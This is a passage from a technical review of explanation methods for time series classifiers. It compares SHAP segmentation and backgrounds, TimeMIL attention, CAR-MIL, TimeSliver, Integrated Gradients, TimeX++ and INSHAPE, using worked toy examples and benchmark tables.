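Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, compared equal segments with seven methods that look for natural boundaries, such as sudden changes in the average, on five data sets and four classifiers. Equal segments did as well or better in most cases, even though they can cut a meaningful pattern in half, and they take almost no computation. The number of segments mattered more than the method of choosing boundaries.

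Uneven segments also need a correction. If every time point gets its segment's value, the time points in a 100-point segment with a value of 1.0 rank above those in a 10-point segment with a value of 0.5. Papadeas and colleagues divide each segment's value by its length, which gives 0.01 and 0.05 per time point and reverses the order. The time-point values then add up to the segment's value. This correction improved the scores most on the data sets with the most uneven segments and made practically no difference where the segments were equal in length.

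*ShapeX* instead learns the segments. It trains a small set of shapelets to distinguish the classes and uses the stretches of a series that match them as players. In an ECG, a segment could then contain the whole QRS complex, the sharp main spike of a heartbeat. To remove a segment, ShapeX replaces it with a straight line between the values at its ends, which avoids sudden jumps. It also considers only coalitions of connected segments, so the number of classifier runs per segment grows in proportion to the number of segments rather than exponentially.

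The results of Papadeas and colleagues do not rule out this approach, because none of their seven methods learned its segment boundaries from the class labels. But ShapeX learns the patterns that distinguish the classes in the data, which may not be the ones the classifier uses. It always replaces the time points outside its segments, so it can never give credit to a pattern that the classifier uses but the shapelets miss.

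### Evidence on the background

To test the effect of the background, Le Nguyen and Ifrim wrote a classifier by hand, so that they knew the correct explanation. Each series contains two sine waves, and the classifier outputs "positive" if their frequencies add up to more than 60. The correct explanation scores each time point in a wave as that wave's frequency minus 30, and every other time point as zero. The table shows how closely TSHAP matched this explanation, measured by cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

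| Background | Probability of the background's predicted class | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.00 | −0.174 |
| Average of the training series | 0.99 | 0.708 |
| Average of the class averages | 1.00 | 0.646 |
| All 30 training series in turn | 0.62 | 0.906 |
| Two waves of frequency 30 | 0.54 | 0.911 |

Le Nguyen and Ifrim conclude that a good background should lie near the decision boundary, where the classifier is undecided. The two best backgrounds do, but the other three are about equally far from it and their results still range from −0.174 to 0.708. The test also favours the last background, since the correct explanation measures each wave against a frequency of 30. With a background of zeros, SHAP explains how a series differs from silence. Silencing part of either wave in a negative series keeps the sum below 60, so the classifier's answer stays the same and there is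 nothing to explain. The result is a poor explanation for most purposes, though not a calculation error.

Serramazza and colleagues found a similar effect on much longer series. They placed two waves at random in the first half of a series of 20,000 time points and divided the series into 20 equal windows. With their background, the average of the class averages, SHAP selected all 10,000 time points of the first half and none of the second. With a background of zeros, it selected only 3,000. Feature ablation, which takes much less computation, selected 9,000 with their background and 6,000 with zeros.

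Papadeas and colleagues found smaller differences between backgrounds on real data. A background of zeros usually did about as well as the average training series, and the average did better in most of the exceptions. For MiniROCKET on GunPoint, the average was better on one measure of explanation quality and zeros on another. Using several random training series as the background improved the results slightly but took much longer.

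Some networks do not need replacement values for the inputs that SHAP leaves out. The forecasting model in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) ignores those inputs by changing its attention weights. This and grouping the inputs made SHAP several orders of magnitude faster than a standard implementation. The method does not carry over to the convolutional classifiers in the MILLET comparison because their encoders have no attention weights.

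## TimeMIL and attention weights as explanations

Many networks compute attention weights while they predict, so getting these weights doesn't require the extra model runs that SHAP does. An attention head takes a weighted average of the embeddings, and a time point's weight looks like a natural measure of how much that point mattered. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024) built *TimeMIL*, a classifier for series with several channels, around this idea.

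### How TimeMIL classifies a series

TimeMIL treats a series as a bag and each time point as an item that holds the values of all channels at that moment. Unlike MILLET, it keeps the classical MIL assumption, applied to each class separately, that a series belongs to a class if and only if at least one of its time points does. It is trained with a separate binary loss for each class and predicts the class with the highest probability. However, the network does not enforce the assumption, because it never assigns classes to individual time points.

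A prediction takes five steps:

1. An InceptionTime encoder turns the series into one embedding of 128 numbers per time point.
2. The pooling head adds a class token to the list of embeddings. This is an extra vector that belongs to no time point and starts with the same learned values for every series.
3. The head adds a positional encoding to the embeddings.
4. Self-attention replaces every vector in the list, including the class token, with a weighted average of transformed versions of all the vectors. The class token thereby collects information from the whole series.
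5. After repeating steps 3 and 4 once, the head passes only the class token to a classifier with two layers, which computes the class scores.

The weight that the class token gives to time point t depends on how well two vectors match. One is a query q, computed from the class token, and the other is a key $k_t$ of length d, computed from the embedding:

$$a_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u=1}^{T}\exp(q \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}$$

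Self-attention alone ignores the order of the embeddings, so step 3 adds a positional encoding. MILLET uses a fixed pattern of sines and cosines, but TimeMIL computes its encoding from the embeddings. It slides three wavelets (short curves with a central peak and a dip on either side) along each feature and adds up the results. Training sets the width and position of each wavelet. If a pattern occurs an hour later, its encoding moves with it, except near the ends of the series. The encoding therefore describes a time point's surroundings more than its position in the series.

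Chen and colleagues justify this design with a theorem about entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Within a class, the entropy of a whole series is never larger than the sum of the entropies of its time points. For example, if two measurements are always equal and each is a coin flip, their joint entropy is one bit, while their separate entropies add up to two. The theorem describes only the data, so it shows that a model can gain by using the links between time points, but not that self-attention finds them better than the convolutional encoder beneath it.

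### Accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested TimeMIL on 26 data sets from the UEA archive, the multichannel counterpart of the UCR archive. Its accuracy averaged 77.4%, compared with 72.6% for TodyNet, the best of ten rivals, whose results they copied from earlier publications. Some of the largest gains came on two data sets with only 15 test series each, AtrialFibrillation and StandWalkJump. On both, TimeMIL classified 11 series correctly and TodyNet 7. Those eight extra correct classifications account for more than two fifths of TimeMIL's average lead. On PenDigits, where each series has only eight time points, TimeMIL scored 60.0% and TodyNet 98.7%.

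In a comparison of pooling heads on the same 26 data sets, plain averaging reached 71.5%, an attention head 73.9%, MILLET's conjunctive pooling 74.6% and TimeMIL 77.4%. TimeMIL still reached 76.1% without any positional encoding, so the class token and self-attention contributed more than the wavelet encoding.

The lead disappeared in a later test on larger medical data sets. In *Smarter Together*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) retrained several models on five-second pieces of PTB-XL recordings and 30-second pieces of sleep EEG. Li and Chen had both worked on TimeMIL. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs.

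| Model | PTB-XL | Sleep EEG |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | 74.5 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| Plain attention | 74.8 ± 0.3 | 85.5 ± 0.4 |
| MILLET | 74.6 ± 0.4 | 85.2 ± 0.4 |
| TimeMIL | 73.9 ± 0.9 | 84.7 ± 0.8 |
| QTrans-Pooling | 74.3 ± 0.2 | 85.8 ± 0.4 |

QTrans-Pooling is Li and colleagues' variant of TimeMIL's head. The differences are about as small as the variation between runs, so the case for TimeMIL depends heavily on its explanations.

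### What an attention weight leaves out

TimeMIL explains a decision by the attention weights from the class token to the time points. Chen and colleagues plot these weights for two UEA data sets and for synthetic series in which one class contains a pulse. The weights are high on the pulse, but a simple threshold would find it too, because its values are around 5 and the noise is around 0. Chen and colleagues knew where each pulse was but report no localisation score.

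An attention weight also contains less information than a time-point score. For example, an attention head with a linear classifier might give the four time points of the toy series weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4.

| | Time point 1 | Time point 2 | Time point 3 | Time point 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Score for A before weighting | 0 | 4 | 1 | −1 | |
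| Contribution to A | 0 | 1.6 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 1.3 |
| Contribution to B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Time points 2 and 4 have the same attention weight, although one is the main evidence for A and the other counts against it. The same weights apply to B, to which neither point contributes. Because the classifier acts after the weighting, reversing the signs of its weights for A would change the class score from 1.3 to −1.3 but leave the attention map unchanged.

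With a linear classifier, multiplying each attention weight by the score beneath it gives the signed contributions in the table. This does not work for TimeMIL, which has two rounds of self-attention with eight sets of weights each, followed by a two-layer classifier. The second round also works on embeddings that the first has already mixed.

### How attention weights score in tests

MILLET's attention head shows how much the missing information matters. On the UCR archive, Early and colleagues measured an average AOPCR of −0.104 for single networks with this head and 0.351 for ensembles, while every head that scores time points averaged more than 5. The attention and additive heads compute the same class scores, so the poor result comes from reading the weights without the classifier and has little to do with how the network reaches its prediction. In the toy series, a deletion test that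 followed the attention weights would remove time points 2 and 4 first, although removing one lowers the score for A and removing the other raises it.

Pandey and colleagues tested attention on four synthetic data sets in which the positions of the important time points are known. They trained an ordinary transformer, a network built from layers of self-attention, and used "attention tracing" to estimate the importance of each time point from the attention weights. They also applied Grad-SAM, which multiplies these weights by the gradients of the model's output. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve.

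| Explanation | FreqSum | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Attention tracing | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Attention tracing was no better than chance, although the transformer had evidently found the patterns, since it classified 95% of the FreqSum series and all of the others correctly. Using the gradients, which carry information about what the later layers do with each time point, gave better explanations.

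The gradients did not help on real data. When Pandey and colleagues retrained models on the top-ranked time points of sleep EEG, attention tracing scored 63.2 and Grad-SAM 62.1, compared with 62.7 for random time points. The transformer was the least accurate of their four networks on this data set, at 68%, so there may have been less for its explanations to show.

Neither test included TimeMIL. The closest evidence comes from pathology, where a bag is a microscope slide and the items are small patches of it. TransMIL, an older network for such slides, also collects information in a class token through self-attention. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a plain attention head on CAMELYON16, a set of lymph-node slides with tumours marked by experts. TransMIL was slightly better at separating slides with and without cancer, with an area under the ROC curve of 99.9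 out of 100 against 98.7. But its attention located the tumours far less well, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 28.2 against 93.2. Self-attention moves information between patches before the class token collects it, so the token can receive information about a tumour from a patch that contains none. The same could happen between TimeMIL's time points.

### Is attention an explanation?

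Researchers who work on language had this argument in 2019. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, showed that very different attention weights often lead to nearly the same prediction. The toy series allows the same trick:

| | Time point 1 | Time point 2 | Time point 3 | Time point 4 | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of weights | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.38 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
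| Second set of weights | 0 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The class scores are identical, but the highest weight moves from time point 2 to time point 4, and time points 1 and 3 swap weights, with one ignored and the other getting a fifth of the attention. Long series allow far more such changes. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith removed inputs in order of attention and found that they could change the decision with fewer removals when they also used gradients to rank the inputs.

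Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a trained model's attention weights cannot vary freely from one example to the next, because the model computes them from the input with parameters that all examples share. Finding another set of weights by hand is therefore weak evidence of what the model could have learned. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

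Both sides have a point, and they disagree partly about what an explanation should do. The weights multiply the embeddings, so in a network with a single attention head, a weight of zero means that the head ignored that embedding. The weights can also work well as a filter, and plain attention did locate the tumours in CAMELYON16, but a filter does not give the reason for a decision. In the example above, the contributions to A are 0, 1.68, 0 and −0.38 with the first set of weights and 0, 1.52, 0.20 and −0.42 with the second. Time point 2 is the main reason for A in both cases, and only the attention map suggests otherwise.

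### Separate attention for each class and channel

QTrans-Pooling addresses the problem that all classes share one attention map. It gives each class its own token, and each token computes its own weights over the time points. For class c, the weight of time point t is

$$a_{t,c} = \sigma\left(\frac{q_c \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d}} - \log T\right)$$

The sigmoid σ replaces softmax, so the weights of the time points no longer have to add up to a fixed total. The term log T keeps the weights small in long series. If query and key do not match at all, the weight is 1/(T + 1).

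An ECG can now have one map for heart attack and another for thickened heart muscle. The weights still have no sign, so a high weight on the heart-attack map may mark evidence against a heart attack. MILLET's conjunctive pooling produces signed scores for every class, so Li and colleagues are wrong to argue that it explains only its final prediction.

They tested the maps by giving them to general-purpose AI models that can read plots, not by deletion or against known positions. In 30 hard cases, the classifier's first choice was wrong, but the correct label was on a short list of candidates. With the list alone, ChatGPT-4.0 chose correctly in 13 cases, and with the list and the maps in 27. Two smaller models improved from 7 to 25 and from 7 to 27. The maps clearly helped the AI models, but this does not show that the maps were faithful to the classifier, whose first choice was wrong in all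 30 cases.

TimeMIL's attention map, like a class activation map, has one value per time point for all channels together. Chen and colleagues list attention across channels as future work. HITS, another classifier, estimates the importance of channels separately.

### Training attention with a counterfactual

CAR-MIL tries to recover the missing sign. Its starting point is the counterfactual explanation, which asks what small change would have led to a different answer. The network has two attention branches that share one encoder and one classifier. The main branch makes the prediction, and the counterfactual branch learns similar weights that lead to a different result. If $S_c$ and $S_c^{\text{cf}}$ are the two branches' scores for class c, their difference is $\Delta_c = S_c - S_c^{\text{cf}}$, and the loss for a bag of class y includes the term

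$$L_{\text{diff}} = \log\left(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{\Delta_k - \Delta_y}\right)$$

This term falls when the main branch favours the correct class more strongly than the counterfactual branch. Another term penalises differences between the two branches' attention values before softmax, so the counterfactual branch has to make small changes that affect the prediction.

In the toy series, suppose the correct class is A and the main branch has the weights 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. If the counterfactual branch moves 0.2 of the weight from time point 2 to time point 1, the score for A falls from 1.3 to 0.5 and the score for B rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The main scores minus the counterfactual scores are 0.8 and −0.2, so the loss term is log(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.31, compared with 0.69 if the branches were identical. Subtracting the counterfactual weights from the main ones gives −0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, which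 correctly marks time point 2 as evidence for A and time point 1 as evidence against it.

Chraki and colleagues tested this on bags of handwritten digits, where they knew which digits supported or opposed the label. In Four Bags, the class depends on whether a bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. In Adjacent Pairs, a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. The table shows areas under the precision-recall curve, out of 100, first for supporting digits only, then averaged over supporting and opposing digits.

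| Explanation | Adjacent Pairs, supporting | Adjacent Pairs, both | Four Bags, supporting | Four Bags, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.2 | 54.2 | 30.6 | 31.2 |
| Plain attention | 76.9 | 61.5 | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| CAR-MIL | 85.7 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 89.7 |

Plain attention found the supporting digits well. To find opposing digits, Chraki and colleagues reversed its ranking, so that low attention counted as evidence against the label. On Four Bags, the average of 53.1 implies a score of only about 19 for the opposing digits, worse than the roughly 32 of a random ranking. This is probably because opposing digits also matter to the decision and so get high attention. CAR-MIL's second branch almost completely solved this problem.

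CAR-MIL was less effective with TransMIL, the case most relevant to TimeMIL. Adding the counterfactual branch raised TransMIL's score for locating tumours on CAMELYON16 only from 28.2 to 32.6, still far below that of plain attention. Chraki and colleagues did not test CAR-MIL on time series.

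## TimeSliver: explanations from a linear sum over segments

In TimeMIL, self-attention mixes the time points before the classifier scores them, so the attention weights do not measure how much each time point contributes to a class score. TimeSliver, which Pandey and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, keeps the parts of the series separate until the last step. It cuts the series into short overlapping segments, describes each segment in two ways, multiplies the two descriptions and sums the products over all segments. Because a linear classifier follows, each segment's contribution to a class score can be calculated exactly. The published attributions are these contributions, rescaled, and do not add up to the score.

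### From segments to a class score

A segment is m consecutive time points, and each segment starts one time point after the previous one. A series of length T therefore has K = T − m + 1 segments, or 491 for a FordA series with 500 time points and m = 10.

TimeSliver describes each segment in two ways. A single convolution with filters of length m turns segment k into d numbers (12 or 36 in the experiments), which form row k of a matrix Q. TimeSliver also divides the range of each channel into n bins and computes the share of the segment's measurements in each bin. With three bins, a segment whose four measurements are low, low, medium and high becomes (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). These shares form row k of a matrix Z, which has n columns per channel.

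The model then computes $P = Z^\top Q$, or written out,

$$P_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} Z_{ki}\,Q_{kj}$$

An entry of P is large if feature j is strong in segments with many measurements in bin i. The size of P doesn't depend on the length of the series, which helps keep the model small. On the seven data sets in the main experiments, TimeSliver had 5,078 to 20,576 parameters, while the convolutional network (CNN) used for comparison had 42,058 to 224,938.

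The class score is a weighted sum of the entries of P. As with class activation maps, changing the order of the sums splits the score along the time axis:

$$S_c = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij,c}\,P_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{k,c}, \qquad s_{k,c} = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij,c}\,Z_{ki}\,Q_{kj}$$

The number $s_{k,c}$ is segment k's exact contribution to class c. MILLET's instance pooling uses the same weights for every time point, but TimeSliver's feature weights depend on the bins, so the same rising edge can count for a class at high values and against it at low values.

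The sum loses the order of the segments, so Pandey and colleagues added a positional encoding to the raw series before the convolution for the three of seven data sets where it improved accuracy. They also average-pool P before the classifier. Pooling is linear too, so the result is still a sum over segments.

### The published attributions

Suppose a series has five measurements (low, low, high, low, low) and the segments have length 2. There are two bins and one feature, and class A has a weight of −1 for the low bin and 3 for the high bin.

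| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of low values | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Share of high values | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Feature | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | |
| Low share × feature | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| High share × feature | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Exact contribution to A | 0 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Published positive attribution | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 3.75 |
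| Published negative attribution | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 |

The two entries of P are 3.5 and 2.5, so the class score is −3.5 + 3 × 2.5 = 4. The exact contributions also add up to 4.

To get the published attributions, Pandey and colleagues first take the sign $\sigma_{ij}$ of each weight. They separate the products that support the class from those that oppose it and divide each group by its largest value in the series:

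$$\phi_k^{+} = \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij,c}|\,\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(\sigma_{ij} Z_{ki} Q_{kj})}{\max_l \mathrm{ReLU}(\sigma_{ij} Z_{li} Q_{lj})}, \qquad \phi_k^{-} = \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij,c}|\,\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(-\sigma_{ij} Z_{ki} Q_{kj})}{\max_l \mathrm{ReLU}(-\sigma_{ij} Z_{li} Q_{lj})}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A tiny constant in the denominator, omitted here, prevents division by zero. In the example, the low bin has a negative weight, so its products 0, 2, 0.5 and 1 count against A. Dividing them by 2 gives the negative attributions 0, 1, 0.25 and 0.5.

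The division discards how much each entry of P contributes to the class score. If an entry has a weight of 3 and its largest product is 0.001, the segment with that product gets a positive attribution of 3 for adding 0.003 to the score. Splitting by sign causes a different problem. Segment 2 has the highest negative attribution, although on balance it is the main evidence for A. A user who deleted it as evidence against A would lower the score for A by 4. Segment 4, the only one that on balance counts against A, has the second-highest negative attribution.

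Pandey and colleagues prove that, without the division, their attributions add up to the class score when the products all support the class or all oppose it. This condition on the products is unnecessary. Without the division, subtracting the negative attributions from the positive ones gives the exact contributions for any series.

The published version finds planted patterns better. On four synthetic data sets, its areas under the precision-recall curve were 0.94, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.99. Leaving out the division lowered the first two to 0.91 and 0.94. The variant without ReLU, which is closest to the exact contributions, scored 0.91, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.99. These results are a reason to prefer the published version for localisation but not for faithfulness. If the exact contributions point away from the planted pattern, either the model's sum draws on other parts of the series or positive and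 negative contributions cancel within the pattern.

### Why TimeSliver uses bins

Pandey and colleagues tested replacing the bin shares in Z with a projection of the raw measurements. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 17% on average over the four synthetic data sets. On FreqSum it fell from 0.94 to 0.66. They argue that large raw measurements produce large products whether or not they matter for the class. Bin shares lie between 0 and 1, which limits this effect but does not remove it, because the convolution still works on the raw values. Two other ways of assigning bins gave 0.94 and 0.93, so the exact binning method seems to matter little.

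The length of the segments matters more. On FreqSum, segments of a single time point led to poor accuracy and explanations, because one measurement does not show a wave. Explanations also got worse when segments were longer than ten time points, since a segment gets one value even if only a small part of it is relevant. Pandey and colleagues used lengths of 4 to 10 for most data sets, and combined lengths 4 and 7 for two of them. They used a length of 1 for the animal sounds, where each time point already describes a short stretch of sound through 40 channels.

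### Finding planted patterns

FreqSum has six channels and 500 time points. Two of the channels each contain a sine wave lasting 100 time points, and the class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to more than 60. SeqComb-UV has one channel with two rising or falling stretches, and their combination determines the class. SeqComb-MV is the four-channel version. In LowVar, the class depends on which channel has a stretch with unusually little variation and on the level of that stretch.

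Most of TimeSliver's competitors are post-hoc methods. Integrated Gradients starts from a reference series $x'$, often all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the real series, adding up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_t = (x_t - x'_t)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_t}\,d\alpha$$

The values add up to the difference between the class scores of the two series. Suppose a filter adds two neighbouring measurements, subtracts 3 and replaces negative results with zero, and half of its output goes into the class score. If the measurements are 2 and 2 and the reference is all zeros, the filter's output is zero for the first three quarters of the path. Over the last quarter, the gradient is 0.5 for each measurement, so each gets 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25, as it does with SHAP. DeepSHAP appears in the tables below as DeepLiftSHAP, and DeepLIFT is the same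 method with a single reference.

*TimeX++* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains additional networks to explain a finished classifier. One network chooses which measurements to keep, and random noise fills the gaps. A second network turns the result into a series that resembles the real data. Training rewards both networks when the classifier makes the same prediction for this series as for the original, and penalties encourage compact, connected selections. The explanation is a mask without signs, so it doesn't show whether a measurement supports or opposes the prediction.

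The table shows areas under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking scores between 0.08 and 0.35. COLOR is an earlier protein-sequence model by members of the same team.

| Explanation | FreqSum | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| DeepLiftSHAP | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
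| TimeX++ | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| COLOR | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| TimeSliver | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

TimeSliver leads on all four data sets, by a wide margin on two. But the methods explain different trained models: Pandey and colleagues applied the post-hoc methods to a CNN and the attention-based ones to a transformer, while COLOR and TimeSliver explain their own predictions. All the models classified at least 93% of the series correctly, but they may have done so in different ways. A CNN that recognises a wave from its first few cycles would get a low score even with a perfect explanation. FreqSum also suits TimeSliver, because a model that adds up segments only needs each wave's contribution to grow with its frequency.

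The TimeX++ figures may even come from a third kind of model. On SeqComb-UV, SeqComb-MV and LowVar, Liu and colleagues had reported 0.847, 0.759 and 0.947 for explanations of a transformer, which round to the values in the table. Pandey and colleagues' results for Integrated Gradients differ clearly from those of Liu and colleagues (0.576, 0.330 and 0.869), so it seems likely that Pandey and colleagues copied the TimeX++ row rather than measuring it on the CNN.

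A fair comparison would apply every method to the same TimeSliver network. Gradient methods are poorly suited to this because a small change in a measurement usually leaves it in the same bin, so the gradient through Z is zero almost everywhere. Integrated Gradients would therefore miss that part of the calculation. KernelSHAP would work because it needs only the model's outputs.

### Retraining on real data

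On real data, Pandey and colleagues retrained models on the top-ranked time points. The table shows the retrained models' average accuracy, in percent, across all masking levels.

| Explanation | Sleep EEG | FordA | Animal sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.66 | 73.89 | 67.90 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.92 | 67.80 | 72.26 |
| Grad-CAM | 67.23 | 81.43 | 69.79 |
| DeepLiftSHAP | 65.34 | 85.30 | 70.55 |
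| DeepLIFT | 80.43 | 93.11 | 63.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | 83.19 | 93.65 | 63.69 |
| TimeX++ | 74.10 | 87.85 | 73.24 |
| TimeSliver | 83.99 | 93.87 | 74.30 |

TimeSliver is best on all three data sets, but it leads the best competitor by only 0.80, 0.22 and 1.06 points. On sleep EEG, the lead is about as large as the standard deviations (0.61 for TimeSliver and 0.89 for Integrated Gradients). Pandey and colleagues retrained four architectures, including TimeSliver itself, which may slightly favour its own selection.

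The better argument for TimeSliver is that it performs well consistently across datasets. Integrated Gradients comes close to it on EEG and FordA but does worse than random on the animal sounds, where TimeX++ comes closest. Using zeros as the reference input may explain part of this pattern. Zeros are the default reference for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT in Captum, the library Pandey and colleagues used, and their retraining test also masks with zeros.

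The CNN was more accurate than TimeSliver on two of the data sets. It classified 78% of the sleep recordings and 92% of the FordA series correctly, compared with 72% and 88% for TimeSliver. Explaining the CNN with Integrated Gradients could keep this higher accuracy and do only slightly worse on this test.

Pandey and colleagues also masked the 2% of time points that counted most strongly against the predicted class. On sleep EEG, this raised the class score by 0.26 for TimeSliver and by 0.16 for Integrated Gradients, although scores from two networks may not be on the same scale. On FordA, the score rose by only 0.02 for both, and on the animal sounds, masking lowered it for every method. They conclude that most of these series contain no evidence against the class. The methods may instead have missed it, since TimeSliver's negative attributions can rank a supporting segment first.

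### Integrated Gradients and TimeX++ in other tests

The order of the post-hoc methods depends heavily on the test. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that common masking tests underrate Integrated Gradients because they remove all the top-ranked time points at once. If one time point adds 4 to a class score and another subtracts 4, removing both changes nothing, although both matter. Their own measure removes the time points one by one, starting with the largest absolute attribution, and adds up the changes in the predicted probabilities:

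$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left\lVert F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1})\right\rVert_1$$

K is the number of time points to remove, $x_k$ is the series without its k top-ranked time points, and F gives the probabilities of all classes. On this measure, Integrated Gradients beat TimeX++ on all six real data sets. It scored 0.549 against 0.074 on intensive-care records, and 0.500 against 0.000 on Wafer, a semiconductor-production data set.

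Liu and colleagues had found the opposite for TimeX++ on Wafer. When they set the 10% of measurements that it ranked highest to zero, the classifier's performance fell to 0.40, compared with 0.99 when they set random measurements to zero. They used TimeX++ to explain a transformer, while Jang and colleagues used it to explain a GRU, a recurrent network, so it may work much better on some classifiers than on others.

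The new measure counts every change in the prediction, so it gives an inflated score to a ranking that alternates between supporting and opposing time points, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. They also propose a variant of Integrated Gradients that keeps random stretches of the series unchanged along the path. This variant scored higher than the original on all six data sets, but its values no longer add up to the difference in the model's output.

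*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends TimeX++ to counterfactuals by changing the series only inside the mask until the classifier predicts a different class. On ECG data, the method reached the intended class in 85% of cases with masks covering about 8% of the measurements. CoMTE, an older method, always succeeded but replaced the entire series. Such a test shows that changing the selected part is enough to change the prediction, but not that the classifier relied on that part alone.

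### Accuracy and the limits of a sum

On 26 multichannel data sets from the UEA archive, TimeSliver averaged 75.6% accuracy, against 74.3% for InceptionTime. It led on electrical signals from the body, with 66.9%, but trailed InceptionTime on movement data (90.9% against 96.4%). As with TimeMIL, the average depends heavily on two tiny data sets, AtrialFibrillation and StandWalkJump, where TimeSliver scored 73% and 67% and InceptionTime scored 22% and 42%. These two gaps contribute 2.9 percentage points to the difference in averages, more than TimeSliver's overall lead of 1.3 points.

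In a sum over segments, each term depends on only one segment and, with positional encoding, on where that segment lies, so TimeSliver cannot multiply a measurement near the start by one near the end. Pandey and colleagues tested it on series whose label depends on such products. Its balanced accuracy was 0.76, compared with 0.77 for a fully convolutional network and 0.68 for a transformer. They attribute this result to the fully connected layer after P. If that layer is linear, as in their formulas, it cannot form these products, and the model must have relied on a simpler pattern. If it is not linear, the output is no longer an exact sum of segment contributions.

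### INSHAPE: choosing whole segments

*INSHAPE* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2026) gives up the linear sum so that the chosen segments can interact. It first divides each series into segments with similar statistical behaviour using PELT, a standard algorithm that looks for boundaries that make each segment as uniform as possible and adds a fixed penalty for every additional boundary. A small transformer, the selector, then gives each segment a probability and selects it at random with that probability. An InceptionTime network classifies the series with all the unselected segments set to zero. The two networks train together, with a penalty on the amount selected.

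The explanation is the set of selected segments, which are contiguous and never overlap. Lee and colleagues argue that people understand connected stretches more easily than scattered time points. Kim and colleagues (2026) pursue the same aim with a post-hoc method in *TimeSeg*.

On 128 UCR data sets, INSHAPE averaged 0.8405 accuracy. SoftShape, the best competitor, reached 0.8400 when it could use the whole series but only 0.7820 when Lee and colleagues restricted it to its selected segments. They did not use the archive's standard data split, so these results are not comparable with MILLET's. On 30 UEA data sets, INSHAPE reached 0.7429 and the best competitor 0.7277.

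INSHAPE selected 2.4 segments per UCR series on average, but these covered 49% of the time points. On the UEA data sets, 1.5 segments covered 55%. Marking half of a heartbeat narrows the search much less than a time-point score does, and it doesn't show whether a segment supports the predicted class or which selected segment mattered most.

The method of cutting the series into segments made a large difference to accuracy. On 18 UCR data sets, PELT reached 0.868, while segments of equal length reached at most 0.799. Papadeas and colleagues had found that equal segments were usually good enough for SHAP, but SHAP explains a classifier that is already trained, whereas in INSHAPE the segments determine the classifier's input.

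To show why interactions matter, Lee and colleagues use series with an upward and a downward peak, where the class depends on which comes first. Four models that only measure how closely a series matches short patterns scored between 0.52 and 0.53, about as well as guessing. TimeSliver without positional encoding would have the same problem, because both classes contain the same segments and the sum ignores their order. With positional encoding, it could in principle solve the task by giving upward peaks lower scores the later they occur, and downward peaks higher ones.

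Lee and colleagues state that INSHAPE's classification depends only on the selected segments. This is true of the values InceptionTime receives, but the positions of the zeros can also reveal the class, as in the retraining tests. Liu and colleagues call this the signalling problem and designed TimeX++ to avoid it by leaving the classifier unchanged. INSHAPE trains its selector and classifier together, so nothing in its training objective prevents the problem. On ECG5000, a data set of single heartbeats, the selected segments did lie in or near the QRS complex, where a cardiologist would look for most of these abnormalities.

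## SEA-Net: a smaller network that keeps the explanation

SEA-Net, short for Selective Evidence Aggregation Network, scores every time point for every class, as MILLET does, and then averages only the highest scores. INSHAPE instead chooses parts of a series before it classifies them. Rehman and Mondal designed SEA-Net for microcontrollers, the small chips in sensors and wearable devices, which have roughly one megabyte of storage.

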